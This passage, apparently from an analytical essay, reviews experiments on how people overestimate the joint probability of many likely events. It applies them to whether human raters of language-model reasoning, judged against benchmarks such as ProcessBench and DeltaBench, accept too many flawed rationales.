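Physicians' overestimation had no significant relation to the number of years since they had qualified. Mathematical training may protect against the error better than professional experience does. In Fischhoff's main experiment, 72 percent of the noncoherent participants were women, compared with 49 percent of the coherent ones, and he thought the most likely reason was a difference in how much mathematics and science they had studied. Arkes and colleagues found no significant difference between male and female physicians, who had presumably had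 more similar training. Neither study measured mathematical training directly.

### Twelve events at once

Fischhoff also tested a longer chain than three spinners. After his participants had judged all twelve sets, he asked them to imagine playing each set once and to estimate the chance that at least one would come up with all three arrows in the dark area. The alternative is that all twelve sets fail, a conjunctive event with twelve components.

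Those components were very likely. Four of the sets fail 87.5 percent of the time, four 98.4 percent and four 99.8 percent, for an average of about 95 percent. All twelve fail with probability 0.545. A chain of twelve steps, each 95 percent reliable, is sound with almost the same probability, 0.540.

The true chance of at least one win was therefore 0.455. The average answers in the four groups ranged from 0.35 to 0.54, with a mean of about 0.46. If we take these averages at face value, people judged a series of twelve highly reliable events almost perfectly.

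They reached that estimate through two mistakes that cancelled out. As earlier results show, they greatly overestimated each set's chance of winning. Combining their own estimates correctly would have given a chance of at least one win between 0.72 and 0.84. They thought the individual events were less reliable than they were, then underestimated how much those supposed risks would add up over twelve attempts.

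The coherent participants are a better test because their estimates for single sets were more accurate. Their average answers imply that all twelve sets would fail with a probability of 0.54 in one group and between 0.62 and 0.77 in the other three. The true value is 0.545, so the errors range from almost none to fairly large.

Fischhoff asked the same question about twelve single spinners, and this time participants had judged each spinner's chance well. Their estimates implied a 0.996 chance that at least one arrow would land in the dark, but their average answer was 0.67. That answer leaves about a one-in-three chance that all twelve would miss, compared with about one in 250 based on their own estimates.

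The average participant also expected about four of the twelve arrows to land in the dark, which was close to correct. But people who expected four to land there did not see that at least one was then almost certain to. The corresponding mistake in a reasoning chain would be to expect several errors in a long solution and still think it had a good chance of containing none.

The twelve single spinners are a poor model of good reasoning steps, though. Their chances of missing ranged from 99.8 percent down to about 16 percent, and few people would trust a chain with a step that is wrong five times out of six. The twelve sets of three had reliable components, but participants misjudged them. Both results also depend on converting an answer about "at least one" into one about "all twelve". People whose probabilities for opposite outcomes don't add up to one might have answered differently if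 Fischhoff had asked about twelve failures directly.

### From three spinners to twenty steps

The error runs in the same direction in all these experiments, but they do not determine its size for long chains. We can see this by applying the results for three spinners, each with a 0.5 chance of success, to a chain of twenty steps, each with a 95 percent chance of being correct. The true chance that the whole chain is sound is 0.358.

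The average estimate for the spinners was 0.34, compared with a product of 0.125. If people overestimate by the same ratio for the chain, they will put its chance of being sound at about 97 percent, which is higher than the probability of one step. But 0.34 is also 57 percent of the way from the product to the probability of a single spinner. Going the same share of the way for the chain, from 0.358 to 0.95, gives about 70 percent. The coherent participants gave about 0.20, only a fifth of the way, which would mean about 48 percent for the chain. The data don't favour any of these extrapolations over the others, and a rater who answered 48 percent would have a much better sense of the danger than one who answered 97.

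High reliability could make the error smaller or larger. With only two or three steps at 95 percent each, people can overestimate joint success only slightly without committing the fallacy, so an experiment might find almost no error. With twenty steps they can overestimate it by much more, but a list of twenty things that can go wrong might also make them more cautious. Even the marble bets, the closest test of reliable steps in a sequence of known length, used seven draws at 90 percent each and measured which bets people preferred, not what probabilities they assigned.

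None of the experiments described here tested claim 2 directly, though such a test would be easy to run. An experimenter could show people a row of twenty spinners, each 95 percent dark, and ask how likely all the arrows are to land in the dark. Other groups could see five, ten or forty spinners, and some could estimate the chance of at least one miss. If most answers for twenty spinners were near the correct figure of 36 percent, claim 2 would be wrong about the chains it is meant to explain. If they were near 70 percent and barely fell for forty spinners, where the correct figure is 13 percent, the claim would be much better supported.

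## Why the estimates come out too high

Psychologists have proposed four explanations that can each account for why people overestimate the chance that two or three events will all happen. People may start from the probability of one step and adjust down too little, average the steps' probabilities, follow the rules of probability but make random errors, or treat each likely step as certain. In longer chains, the size of the error depends on which method people use. For twenty steps that are each 95 percent likely to be correct, the four explanations predict average answers from about 39 percent to near certainty, when the correct figure is 36 percent.

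### Adjusting too little from one step

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the high estimates to anchoring, which means adjusting too little from a number already at hand. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter of Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), describes an experiment in which people estimated the percentage of United Nations members that are in Africa. Those told to start from 10 percent answered 25 percent on average, and those told to start from 65 percent answered 45 percent. Some evidence suggests that warning people about the effect does not remove it.

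The natural anchor for a chain is the reliability of one step. A person estimating the chance that all twenty steps are correct starts at 0.95 and adjusts downward, but not as far as 0.358. The same process would explain why people undervalue a bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven draws, since they start from the 10 percent chance of a single draw and adjust upward too little.

Optimism alone doesn't explain these errors, because people can also underestimate long-run success when the anchor is below the right answer. Gneezy (1996), in *Probability Judgements in Multi-Stage Problems*, used a problem of this kind, a random walk with upward drift. Suppose a gambler wins a dollar with probability 0.6 in each round and otherwise loses a dollar. The probability that she is ahead rises from 0.6 after one round to 0.83 after 21, because bad luck has to last much longer to outweigh her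 advantage. Gneezy gave participants the single-stage probabilities and asked about the long run. Their answers stayed close to the single-stage figures and were systematically too low.

This result counts against optimism as the explanation. It also fits poorly with the idea that people treat each likely stage as certain, because a gambler who was certain to win every round would be certain to finish ahead. But it does not show that people adjust from an anchor, since averaging 21 chances of 0.6 also gives 0.6 without any adjustment.

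A weakness of anchoring as a theory is that it does not say how far people adjust. If k is the share of the distance that they fail to cover, the estimate for the chain is

0.358 + k × (0.95 − 0.358),

and any k between 0 and 1 counts as anchoring. An average in this range can even come from a group in which nobody anchors. If half the group multiplies correctly and the other half answers 0.95, the average is about 0.65. Fischhoff's spinner averages partly hid a split of this kind, between people who were nearly right and people who were several times too high. Anchoring therefore needs evidence from individuals, and ideally from experiments that change the anchor while leaving the correct answer alone.

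### Averaging instead of multiplying

People may also combine the probabilities by the wrong rule. In the configural weighted average model, a person estimates the chance that two events both happen as

β × (lower probability) + (1 − β) × (higher probability),

where the weight β lies between 0.5 and 1. The word "configural" refers to the fact that an event's weight depends on how it compares with the other one, with the less likely event getting the larger weight. Suppose the two probabilities are 0.5 and 0.8, and β is 0.8. The estimate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56, while the product is 0.40. The estimate is also higher than 0.5, so it commits the conjunction fallacy. That will happen whenever the two probabilities differ and the higher one has some weight, because the average is then above the lower one.

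Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, compared this model with multiplication. In their first experiment, 29 students in Basel watched a computer draw marbles from five boxes of solid and striped marbles in various proportions. They saw forty marbles from each box, in exactly the box's proportions. They then estimated the chance of drawing a particular kind of marble from one box, and of drawing two particular kinds from two boxes. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of a bonus. They then repeated the whole procedure.

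On average, the estimates for pairs were too high by 0.18 in the first round and 0.17 in the second, while those for single marbles were too high by only 0.03 or 0.04. About half of the students committed the conjunction fallacy in both rounds. Yet the correlation between the pair estimates and the true probabilities rose from 0.41 to 0.62. The students had become better at telling likely pairs from unlikely ones, but their estimates were still far too high. Someone who averages the two probabilities would behave this way, because the average tends to rise and fall with the product but stays above it.

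Nilsson and colleagues fixed β at 0.8 in advance and checked whether averaging or multiplication came closer to each student's answers, leaving out students who answered inconsistently. Averaging came closer for 14 of 19 students in the first round and 13 of 21 in the second. Its lead was modest, with a typical miss of 0.17 in the first round, compared with 0.20 for multiplication.

The second experiment tested whether people average because multiplying is too much work. Another 41 students saw a hundred marbles from each of four boxes, estimated the chance of a coloured marble from each box, and then judged pairs. They did this three times. For 20 of the students, the computer displayed their own single-box estimates while they judged the pairs. The other 21 had to remember their estimates.

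| | Estimates on display | Estimates from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Average overestimation of pairs | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Correlation with true probabilities | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Conjunction fallacies | 41% | 58% |
| Students closer to averaging | 10 of 20 | 18 of 21 |

The difference in fallacy rates could be due to chance, but the other measures of accuracy clearly improved. Some people evidently know the product rule but abandon it when they have too much to keep in mind. Others average the probabilities even when they have less to keep in mind. In the last round with the display, eight of the 20 students committed the fallacy on fewer than 10 percent of questions and six on more than 90 percent. The display made the averagers more consistent, so they committed the fallacy more often than averagers without the display.

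These results are a problem for anchoring. If the probability of a single event pulls estimates towards it, showing that number on the screen should have made the pair estimates worse. The obstetricians surveyed by Arkes and colleagues did overestimate by more when they had stated the components first. But most of the Basel students had taken a statistics course and could earn money for accuracy, while the doctors may never have thought of multiplying.

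Juslin, Nilsson and Winman defended averaging in 2009. People usually know the component probabilities only roughly. In simulations that Nilsson and colleagues describe, averages of such rough estimates correlated with the true joint probabilities as well as products of those estimates did, and the correlation was highest when β was 0.8. Averaging may also take less effort, because a person can take a large part of the lower probability and add a small part of the higher one.

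Multiplying the reliabilities of the steps magnifies errors in them, but the result can still be much closer to the truth than their average. If each of twenty steps is 95 percent reliable, the chain is sound 36 percent of the time. Someone who judges each step to be 93 percent reliable will get 23 percent for the chain, and someone who judges each to be 97 percent reliable will get 54. The same errors move the average by only two points, but even the correct average, 95 percent, is much further from 36 than either product. The simulations are about putting events in the right order, and averaging also fails at that when chains differ in length. It gives 95 percent both to a five-step chain, which is sound 77 percent of the time, and to a hundred-step chain, which is sound less than 1 percent of the time.

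### Random errors in correct reasoning

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people do reason by probability theory but have unreliable memories. In their model, a person judges how likely an event is by going through remembered occasions and counting those on which it happened. On each occasion there is a probability d of misreading the memory, which means counting the event when it did not happen or missing it when it did. If the event really happened on a share P of the occasions, the average estimate is

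P × (1 − d) + (1 − P) × d = (1 − 2d)P + d.

When d is 0.1, an event with probability 0.358 gets an average estimate of 0.387, and one with probability 0.95 gets 0.86. The misreadings are random, but they don't cancel out. There are more chances to count a rare event by mistake than to miss it, so its estimate comes out too high. The reverse is true for a common event, so its estimate comes out too low.

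On this account, people overestimate the probability of joint events because those events are often improbable, and they should overestimate an equally improbable single event by just as much. The error changes direction at a true probability of one half. A chain of steps that are each 95 percent reliable reaches that point at its half-length of about 13.5 steps, so people should overestimate the soundness of longer chains and underestimate that of shorter ones. The conjunction fallacy occurs when random variation puts the estimate for a joint event above the estimate for one of its components.

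Costello and Watts's evidence comes from combinations of estimates in which the bias should disappear. For any events A and B,

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0.

Under the model, each of the four estimates contains one d, so the d's cancel when two estimates are added and two subtracted. For example, if two independent events have probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, both happen with probability 0.3 and at least one with probability 0.8. With d at 0.1, the average estimates are 0.58, 0.50, 0.34 and 0.74. Three of them are wrong, but 0.58 + 0.50 − 0.34 − 0.74 is still zero. Across two experiments, people's answers combined in this way came very close to zero on average. Costello and Watts also tested combinations in which one d should be left over, and found about the same excess in each.

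They say that a person using rules of thumb would have no reason to produce such a neat cancellation, but someone who averages the two probabilities can produce it. Suppose this person gives a weight of 0.8 to the lower probability when judging "both" and a weight of 0.8 to the higher one when judging "at least one". For the same two events, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5, the answers are 0.52 and 0.58. Both pairs add up to 1.10, so the combination is again zero. The cancellation therefore does not favour noise over this kind of averaging. The constant excess in the other combinations may be harder for an averager to match.

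If random variation caused the fallacy, people whose answers vary most should commit it most. Nilsson and colleagues tested this in their first experiment by asking every question twice, and found practically no correlation between how inconsistent people were and how often they committed the fallacy. In the second experiment, the six students who committed the fallacy on more than 90 percent of questions were the most consistent in their group, with an average correlation of 0.92 between their answers in the last two rounds.

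The noise model makes it hard to explain those six students, who gave the joint event a higher estimate than a component on nearly every question. Under the model, the average estimate for a joint event is never higher than the average estimate for a component, so random errors should make a joint estimate higher than that of any given component no more than about half the time.

The model uses the same d for every event, but Fischhoff's results require different values. His participants judged a single spinner with a 0.002 chance of winning to have a chance of 0.007 to 0.010, which corresponds to a d of less than 0.01. For three spinners with the same joint chance, the average estimate was 0.077, which requires a d of about 0.075. A defender of the model could reply that combinations are more confusing, or that looking at a spinner is unlike recalling past occasions. But if combining events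 adds most of the error, memory noise is not the main explanation.

Noise probably contributes. In the first Basel experiment, 95 percent of the marbles in two of the boxes were solid. On average, students estimated the chance of drawing a solid marble from these boxes at 0.83 and 0.82, and the chance of drawing a striped one at 0.24 and 0.27, when the true chance of a striped one was 0.05. All four averages are closer to one half than the true values are, and they suggest a d of about 0.18. With that d, students would overestimate a pair of marbles with a true probability of 0.25 by about 0.09. If the questions covered solid and striped marbles evenly, the average true probability for all the pairs was 0.25, and noise of this size would account for about half of the overestimation.

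### Taking each step as settled

Anchoring and averaging require a person to have some probability in mind for the steps, but someone reading a proof or a diagnosis usually has none. The reader may decide that line 1 looks right, take it as given while considering line 2, and continue this way to the end. The reader sets aside a small doubt about line 1 and never returns to it. Psychologists have called a version of this idea the best-guess hypothesis since *The best guess hypothesis in multistage inference* (Gettys, Kelly and Peterson, 1973).

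In a multistage, or cascaded, inference, the evidence bears on the final question only through an intermediate stage. *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* gives the example of a witness, not entirely credible, who says that the defendant was at the scene of a crime. The jury has to judge whether he was there before judging whether he committed the crime. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that he was there, a 70 percent chance that he is guilty if he was, and no chance if he wasn't. The probability that he is guilty is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 percent. A juror who decides that he was there and then treats that as certain will estimate 70 percent.

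*Multistage Inference Models for Intelligence Analysis* (Johnson and Halpin, 1974) describes an experiment in which 18 American soldiers worked through 24 problems about an unidentified army division, estimating how likely it was to be each of three types. They had information about the division itself, one of its battalions, or a company within a battalion. Evidence about a company should have made them less sure, because it had to pass through two uncertain stages. But the more stages there were, the more extreme their estimates became compared with the correct ones, because the soldiers underestimated how much certainty is lost through the extra stages.

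Another experiment in the same paper is less favourable to the best-guess idea. In it, 21 people judged reports from sources whose reliability they knew. They became less confident as reliability fell, which would not have happened if they had taken every report as true, but their confidence fell more slowly than it should have. They were generally too cautious, and became overconfident only with the least reliable sources. People can evidently carry an earlier doubt forward to some extent, at least when they are given a number for it.

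Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2015), in *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs*, tested what people do with a doubt they have just expressed. One of their stories was about a lake that had lost its sculpin fish and its crayfish. A single species of snail could have caused both losses, or two other species could each have caused one. Most participants consistently rated the single-species explanation at least as likely as the two-species one. On average, they gave it a 66 percent chance and the two-species explanation 34 percent. They then estimated the chance that bacteria had multiplied in the lake.

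When the story described bacteria as multiplying "occasionally" under either explanation, these participants' predictions averaged 60 percent. The average rose to 71 percent when "usually" was used for the more likely explanation, but was 59 percent when it was used for the less likely one. Participants had just rated the less likely explanation at about one in three, yet it had no effect on their predictions. The researchers later named this belief digitization, because people treat a belief that comes in degrees as either true or false in their next inference.

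People gave the less likely explanation some weight once they had all the numbers. In one version, participants learned that the explanations had chances of 65 and 35 percent, but the story still used "occasionally" and "usually", and they ignored the less likely explanation as before. In another version, the story added that these words meant about 20 and 80 percent of the time. Changing the less likely explanation from "occasionally" to "usually" then raised the average prediction from 34 to 48 percent. The correct figures are 20 and about 41 percent, so participants still gave the less likely explanation too little weight. The researchers suggest that complete numbers make the question look like a maths problem.

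Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2020), in *Belief digitization*, found the same neglect across eight studies, which used several ways to make one hypothesis more plausible than the other. They think people struggle to simulate what would follow in more than one hypothetical world. Johnson and Hill extended the work to predictions of asset prices in *Belief digitization in economic prediction*.

A similar difficulty arises in the cyclist's solution. To check line 3, a reader has to assume that the average speed is 25. That is reasonable, since redoing the line for every other possible speed would be tedious. But the reader makes a mistake if they treat all these assumptions as established at the end. When each step is 95 percent reliable, each assumption ignores only a 5 percent doubt, which is much smaller than the one the snail participants ignored. Over twenty steps, though, the chance of at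 least one error is 64 percent.

### Predictions for longer chains

The table shows what each model predicts for chains whose steps are all 95 percent reliable. Researchers have tested most of these models on only two events at a time, so the figures for long chains are extrapolations.

| | 5 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct probability | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Noise, with d = 0.1 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
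| Anchoring on one step | 0.77 to 0.95 | 0.36 to 0.95 | 0.13 to 0.95 |
| Averaging | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Taking steps as settled | 0.95 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 |

If every step is 0.95 reliable, averaging the steps gives 0.95 however they are weighted. A reader who treats the earlier steps as settled estimates 0.95 if they still remember the doubt about the last step, and 1 if they don't.

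The noise figures assume that a person judges the chain as a single event, by recalling how often similar chains turned out to be sound. A person who instead judged the steps one at a time and then multiplied would trust long chains far too little. Noise would make each step seem 86 percent reliable instead of 95, so a 20-step chain would seem only about 5 percent reliable (0.86²⁰).

Lengthening the chain would distinguish noise from averaging, because estimates would fall under the noise model but not under averaging. Grouping the same steps differently would distinguish some of the other accounts. Suppose an experimenter presents the twenty steps as four blocks of five, each block sound with probability 0.774. The whole chain is still sound with probability 0.36, and the noise model still gives an estimate of 0.39. But someone who averages would now say 0.77 instead of 0.95, and someone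 who anchors would start from 0.77. Someone who treats each likely block as settled would say at least 0.77, and might still be almost certain. If people's answers changed with the grouping, they could not be judging the chain by its actual probability, with or without noise.

In the averaging model, a reader's estimate depends on where a weak step comes in the chain. Suppose nineteen steps are 99 percent reliable and one is 50 percent reliable. The chain is sound about 41 percent of the time, wherever the weak step comes. Suppose also that the reader averages a running estimate with each new step, giving a weight of 0.8 to whichever is lower. If the weak step comes last, the final estimate is about 60 percent. If it comes first, each later step raises the estimate, which ends at about 98 percent. *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* describes the same danger in intelligence reports, where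 adding plausible details to a scenario can make it seem more likely even though each detail makes it less likely.

Someone who treats steps as settled would also be more likely to forget an early doubt than a late one, while in the noise model the order makes no difference. An experiment could distinguish the two explanations by putting the same weak step near the beginning for some readers and near the end for others, without asking anyone to think about twenty probabilities.

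People probably use different methods, and the same person may change methods with the task. About half the Basel students came close to multiplying when the numbers were in front of them, but few did when they had to remember the numbers. The snail participants ignored the smaller possibility until every probability was given as a number. Written reasoning seldom includes such numbers, so readers may well put the chance that it is sound nearer to 95 percent than the averages from spinner experiments suggest. This is uncertain mainly because the snail stories asked for a prediction from one uncertain belief, whereas a reader who has felt a slight doubt at six lines of a long solution may at least remember that there were several.

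## Whether raters accept too many flawed rationales

The people in the experiments on joint success judged spinners, marbles and medical events, whereas raters judge written reasoning. Getting from those experiments to claim 3, that raters who judge rationales as wholes accept too many flawed ones, takes four premises:

1. Many of the rationales that raters see contain at least one wrong step.
2. People who estimate the chance that a long series of likely events will all happen put it too high.
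3. A rater who judges a rationale as a whole relies on an estimate of this kind.
4. The estimate affects the verdict, so the rater accepts flawed rationales that the same rater would reject after judging every step.

Premise 1 is true for hard problems. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had mathematics experts look for the first error in 3,400 solutions by twelve language models. Among solutions with correct final answers, the experts found errors in 3.5 percent on grade-school problems, 18.8 percent on a set of competition problems, and 32.2 and 51.8 percent on two harder sets that include Olympiad problems. Those models are from 2024 or earlier, and the experts could count a missing justification as an error. Yeadon and colleagues tested newer models on hard physics questions and did not count omitted proofs as errors. They found errors in about one in six solutions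 with correct answers.

Most of the evidence for premise 2 involves two or three events at a time, so the premise is plausible but untested for long chains.

Premise 3 is the weakest of the four.

### Reading for mistakes

A rater reads the rationale and looks for mistakes, without being told that each line is 95 percent reliable or asked for a joint probability. Whatever they believe about long chains, raters who see in line 2 of the cyclist's solution that the two speeds can't simply be averaged will reject the solution, and those who miss this will probably accept it. A gambler has only the odds to go on, because inspecting a spinner won't show where the arrow will stop, whereas a rater can check the lines themselves.

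This objection defeats premise 3 as it stands. But raters miss some errors, and a model of checking shows how much that matters. Suppose a rater catches each wrong step with probability d and never objects to a right one. (This d is unrelated to the memory errors in the noise model.) The rater accepts a chain if they object to none of its steps.

A step gets past the rater if it is right, which has probability p, or if it is wrong and the rater misses it, which has probability (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − (1 − p)d. The share of passed steps that are right is therefore p divided by that sum, and for n independent steps

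P(chain is sound | rater accepts it) = [p / (1 − (1 − p)d)]ⁿ.

Of 1,000 twenty-step chains in which each step is 95 percent reliable, about 358 are sound, and the rater accepts all of them. If d is 0.8, the rater also accepts about 84 of the 642 unsound chains, so 81 percent of the 442 accepted chains are sound. The table gives this percentage for other chain lengths and other raters, with the same step reliability.

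| Wrong steps that the rater catches | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 88% | 59% | 7% |
| 80% | 95% | 81% | 35% |
| 90% | 97% | 90% | 59% |

The rater who catches 80 percent of wrong steps rejects more than 98 percent of 100-step chains, but most of the chains the rater accepts are still unsound.

In this model, a step that is 95 percent reliable before the rater reads it is about 99 percent reliable once the rater has passed it, since 0.95/0.96 is about 0.99. Applying the product rule to the new figure raises the half-length, the number of steps at which a chain is as likely as not to be sound, from 13.5 to about 66.

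When errors are rare, the share of accepted chains that are sound depends almost entirely on the average number of errors the rater misses per chain, which is n(1 − p)(1 − d). For twenty steps at 95 percent accuracy and a d of 0.8, the rater misses 20 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.2 errors per chain, so the share is roughly e^(−0.2), or 0.82. With the same d, a hundred steps at 99 percent also give 0.2 missed errors and a share of about 0.82, so a more accurate model that writes longer rationales can fail to raise the share.

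The laboratory findings may still matter for a different judgment, which is how confident a rater should be in a rationale after finding no error in it. A rater who has found no mistake in twenty lines may reason that each line is about 99 percent certain and therefore feel about 99 percent certain of the whole, when the right figure is about 82 percent. This is the same mistake as with the spinners.

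### How far to trust the formula

The formula gives the rater two chances to catch a chain with two wrong steps. Often there is really only one chance. In the cyclist's solution, everything after line 2 follows correctly from the wrong speed, so a rater who has accepted 25 will find nothing else to object to. If every unsound chain offers a single chance, the rater with a d of 0.8 accepts 20 percent of them, and the share of accepted chains that are sound is

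0.358 / (0.358 + 0.642 × 0.2) ≈ 0.74

instead of 0.81. At 100 steps the difference is drastic, because the share falls from 35 percent to about 3. Real rationales presumably lie between these cases, since some mistakes produce contradictions further down and others don't.

Raters also object to correct steps, which wastes good rationales without making the accepted ones much less trustworthy. If the same rater wrongly objects to 2 percent of correct steps, accepted twenty-step chains are still sound 81 percent of the time, but the rater rejects about a third of the sound chains, because 0.98²⁰ is about 0.67.

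A more serious problem is that errors tend to be both more common and harder to see on hard problems. In the earlier mixture, steps are right with probability 0.99 on half the problems and 0.91 on the other half. If the rater catches 90 percent of wrong steps on the easy problems and 50 percent on the hard ones, 79 percent of the accepted chains are sound overall, but that share is 98 percent on the easy problems and only 38 percent on the hard ones. A rater who relies on the average will therefore be far too confident in the chains accepted on hard problems, where checking matters most.

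Tests of machine checkers also show that accuracy on single steps is a poor guide to accuracy on whole chains. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) flipped half the statements in logic exercises and tested how well programs could identify the false ones. The best method judged more than 85 percent of statements correctly whether the exercise was short or long, but the share of exercises in which it got every statement right fell as the exercises grew longer. If a program judges 13 statements independently with 85 percent accuracy, it will get them all right only about 12 percent of the time. A rater has an easier job, because one justified objection is enough to reject a chain.

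### What would make raters accept more

Premise 4 has a problem if raters accept every rationale in which they find no fault, because the number of flawed rationales they accept then depends on how many errors they catch, not on how they combine probabilities. A rater who thinks such a rationale is 99 percent likely to be sound will accept the same ones as a rater who knows the figure is 81 percent.

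Overestimation could still affect verdicts in two ways. A rater who feels certain may give a rationale 7 on a scale from 1 to 7 where a better-informed rater would give 5. A rater who assumes most long chains are sound also has less reason to read closely, which would lower d. Both effects are guesses, since the spinner experiments did not measure these behaviours.

Raters who give only a single score can skip lines, and this simpler cause could have a larger effect. Suppose they catch 80 percent of wrong steps when they have to mark every line and 50 percent when they don't. Of the 642 unsound chains, they would accept 84 in the first case and about 245 in the second. Claim 3 would then be true even if every rater understood the product rule. These two catch rates are invented, though, and measured ones are hard to find.

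### Checking the final answer

A rater who has an answer key, or can work out the answer independently, may not need to follow the reasoning. They can reject any chain, however long, that ends in a wrong answer.

Checking the final result works well for many school problems and for programs that a rater can run, but it misses chains that reach the right answer through a wrong step. On ProcessBench's hardest set, more than half of the solutions with correct final answers contained an error. That should concern anyone who wants to know whether they can rely on the model's reasoning for the next problem, though it may not matter to someone who only wants correct answers.

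An answer key doesn't help when the rater has to judge the argument itself. In a well-known study of how people read proofs, described below, all four arguments are about the same true theorem, and three of them fail to prove it. There may also be no key, because the problem is too hard for the rater to solve alone or because the answer is a forecast that nobody can check yet. And if the answer is just yes or no, a flawed chain of reasoning will often reach the right one. In all these cases, the rater has to read the reasoning line by line.

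### Students and mathematicians reading proofs

Mathematics education researchers saw readers accept flawed arguments long before language models wrote rationales. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) gave eight undergraduates four short arguments by other students. Each was meant to prove that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n, but only one did. Working without help, the undergraduates did no better than chance at judging which arguments were valid. They paid attention to surface features such as notation and calculation, and some gave weight to errors in a part of one argument that the proof did not need.

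A reader whose verdicts are at chance accepts sound and unsound arguments equally often, so the twenty-step chains they accept would be sound 36 percent of the time, the same as before anyone read them. Eight students and four arguments make only 32 verdicts, so the students could have had some skill that the result doesn't show. But Selden and Selden suspected that students' ability was even more limited than the students or their teachers realised. This possible lack of awareness matters most for raters, because a rater who knows their d is near zero will at least not be reassured by finding no errors.

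Experts do much better, though not perfectly. Weber (2008) gave the same four arguments to eight research mathematicians. Inglis and Alcock report in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs* that the mathematicians were unanimous on two arguments, while one dissented on the third and two on the fourth. Three of the 32 verdicts, or 9 percent, were therefore dissents, on arguments short enough to fit on a page. It is unclear how much of this disagreement came from oversight and how much from different standards for what a proof may leave out.

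Inglis and Alcock (2012) recorded the eye movements of beginning undergraduates and research mathematicians as they checked purported proofs. The students spent a larger share of their time on surface features. The mathematicians moved back and forth between consecutive lines more often, apparently to work out why one line followed from the one before. The mathematicians, too, sometimes disagreed about whether a short proof was valid.

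Looking back and forth like this matters because a proof can fail without containing a false line. Some undergraduates in these studies accepted an argument for the converse of the theorem (if 3 divides n, then 3 divides n²) as a proof of the theorem itself. Every line of such an argument can be true and follow from the one above. The error is in concluding that the argument proves the theorem, and a reader who checks each line without keeping the theorem in mind will miss it.

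Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, tracked experts reading research papers and the proofs in them and found no evidence of skimming, although mathematicians often say that they first read through a proof quickly for the general idea. So a reader who gives one verdict on a whole proof may still have read it line by line. This supports the objection to premise 3, at least for experts who take the task seriously. Contractors who rate several answers to each prompt may work differently.

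### Experts marking model solutions

ProcessBench is a better guide to careful checking of machine reasoning. The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics, passed an entrance test and were told to verify every step. Even so, they hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, which made their work slower and worse, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three annotators judged each solution. If they disagreed about whether it contained an error or where the first one was, a fourth and then a fifth joined them. The researchers discarded about 30 percent of all solutions, almost always because no three of the five annotators agreed.

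The table shows how often the first three annotators agreed at once, among the solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept.

| Problems | Average steps, flawed solutions | Agreement on flawed solutions | Agreement on correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade school (GSM8K) | 5.3 | 67% | 96% |
| Competition (MATH) | 6.8 | 59% | 92% |
| Olympiad (OlympiadBench) | 8.9 | 53% | 85% |
| Olympiad (Omni-MATH) | 8.6 | 48% | 80% |

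Agreement was harder to reach on flawed solutions than on correct ones, because all three annotators had to choose the same line. The gap between the last two columns therefore doesn't mean that they overlooked half the errors. In the pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, pairs of annotators likewise agreed far more often on whether a solution contained an error than on where it was.

We can roughly estimate individual reliability from these figures. Suppose each annotator independently picks the eventual answer three times in four on the flawed Omni-MATH solutions. Then the first three would agree on 47 percent of the solutions that survive, close to the 48 percent observed. But only about 10 percent of solutions would fail to produce three matching verdicts among five annotators, far fewer than the 30 percent that the researchers discarded overall. Some solutions must therefore have been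 much harder to judge than others, and the discarded ones probably included many of the hardest.

The consensus can also be wrong, since three experts may miss the same mistake. In fewer than 1 percent of cases, the annotators found no error in a solution whose final answer was wrong, but they had the reference answer and so knew there was an error to find. They had no such hint for solutions with the right answer, and the data don't show how many flawed ones they accepted.

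ProcessBench remains a standard test for programs that look for errors. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), for example, uses it to compare several of them. However, the solutions in ProcessBench are short, and fewer than one in ten reach 15 steps.

Longer rationales needed a different procedure. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeltaBench, a collection of 1,236 rationales that averaged about 4,400 tokens. Judging every step would have been too hard for the annotators, so a language model grouped each rationale's steps into sections, about 16 on average. Three annotators with postgraduate degrees and two reviewers worked on each rationale, and another five people made spot checks. The work cost about $15 per rationale.

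He et al. checked the annotators' consistency as the work went on but published no agreement rate, so DeltaBench doesn't give a value for d. They had also used automatic tests to select rationales likely to contain errors, so the annotators weren't judging a typical mixture. DeltaBench does show how much effort a thorough check takes. A contractor who compares four answers and scores each from 1 to 7 would probably catch fewer errors.

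Language models did poorly on the same rationales. When He and colleagues asked general models to list all the wrong sections, the best, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 40.8 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed errors and false alarms. Scores fell as the rationales got longer. Specialised models that scored one section after another did worse overall, but their scores varied less with length. This hints that judging one section at a time makes length less of a problem, but these are old models, and the two groups differed in many other ways.

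### Readers without a key

Raters who lack both expertise and an answer key are in a harder position. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) recreated this position in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed high-school graduates eight problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges, each with an answer from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Half the answers were wrong. Participants knew enough to follow the explanations but mostly not enough to solve the problems, and they earned 25 cents for each correct judgment. About 25 people saw only the answers, and other groups of the same size saw different kinds of explanation.

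| What participants saw | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Answer and full rationale | 75% | 54% |
| Answer and summary of the rationale | 66% | 51% |
| Answer and an argument that it was right | 74% | 58% |
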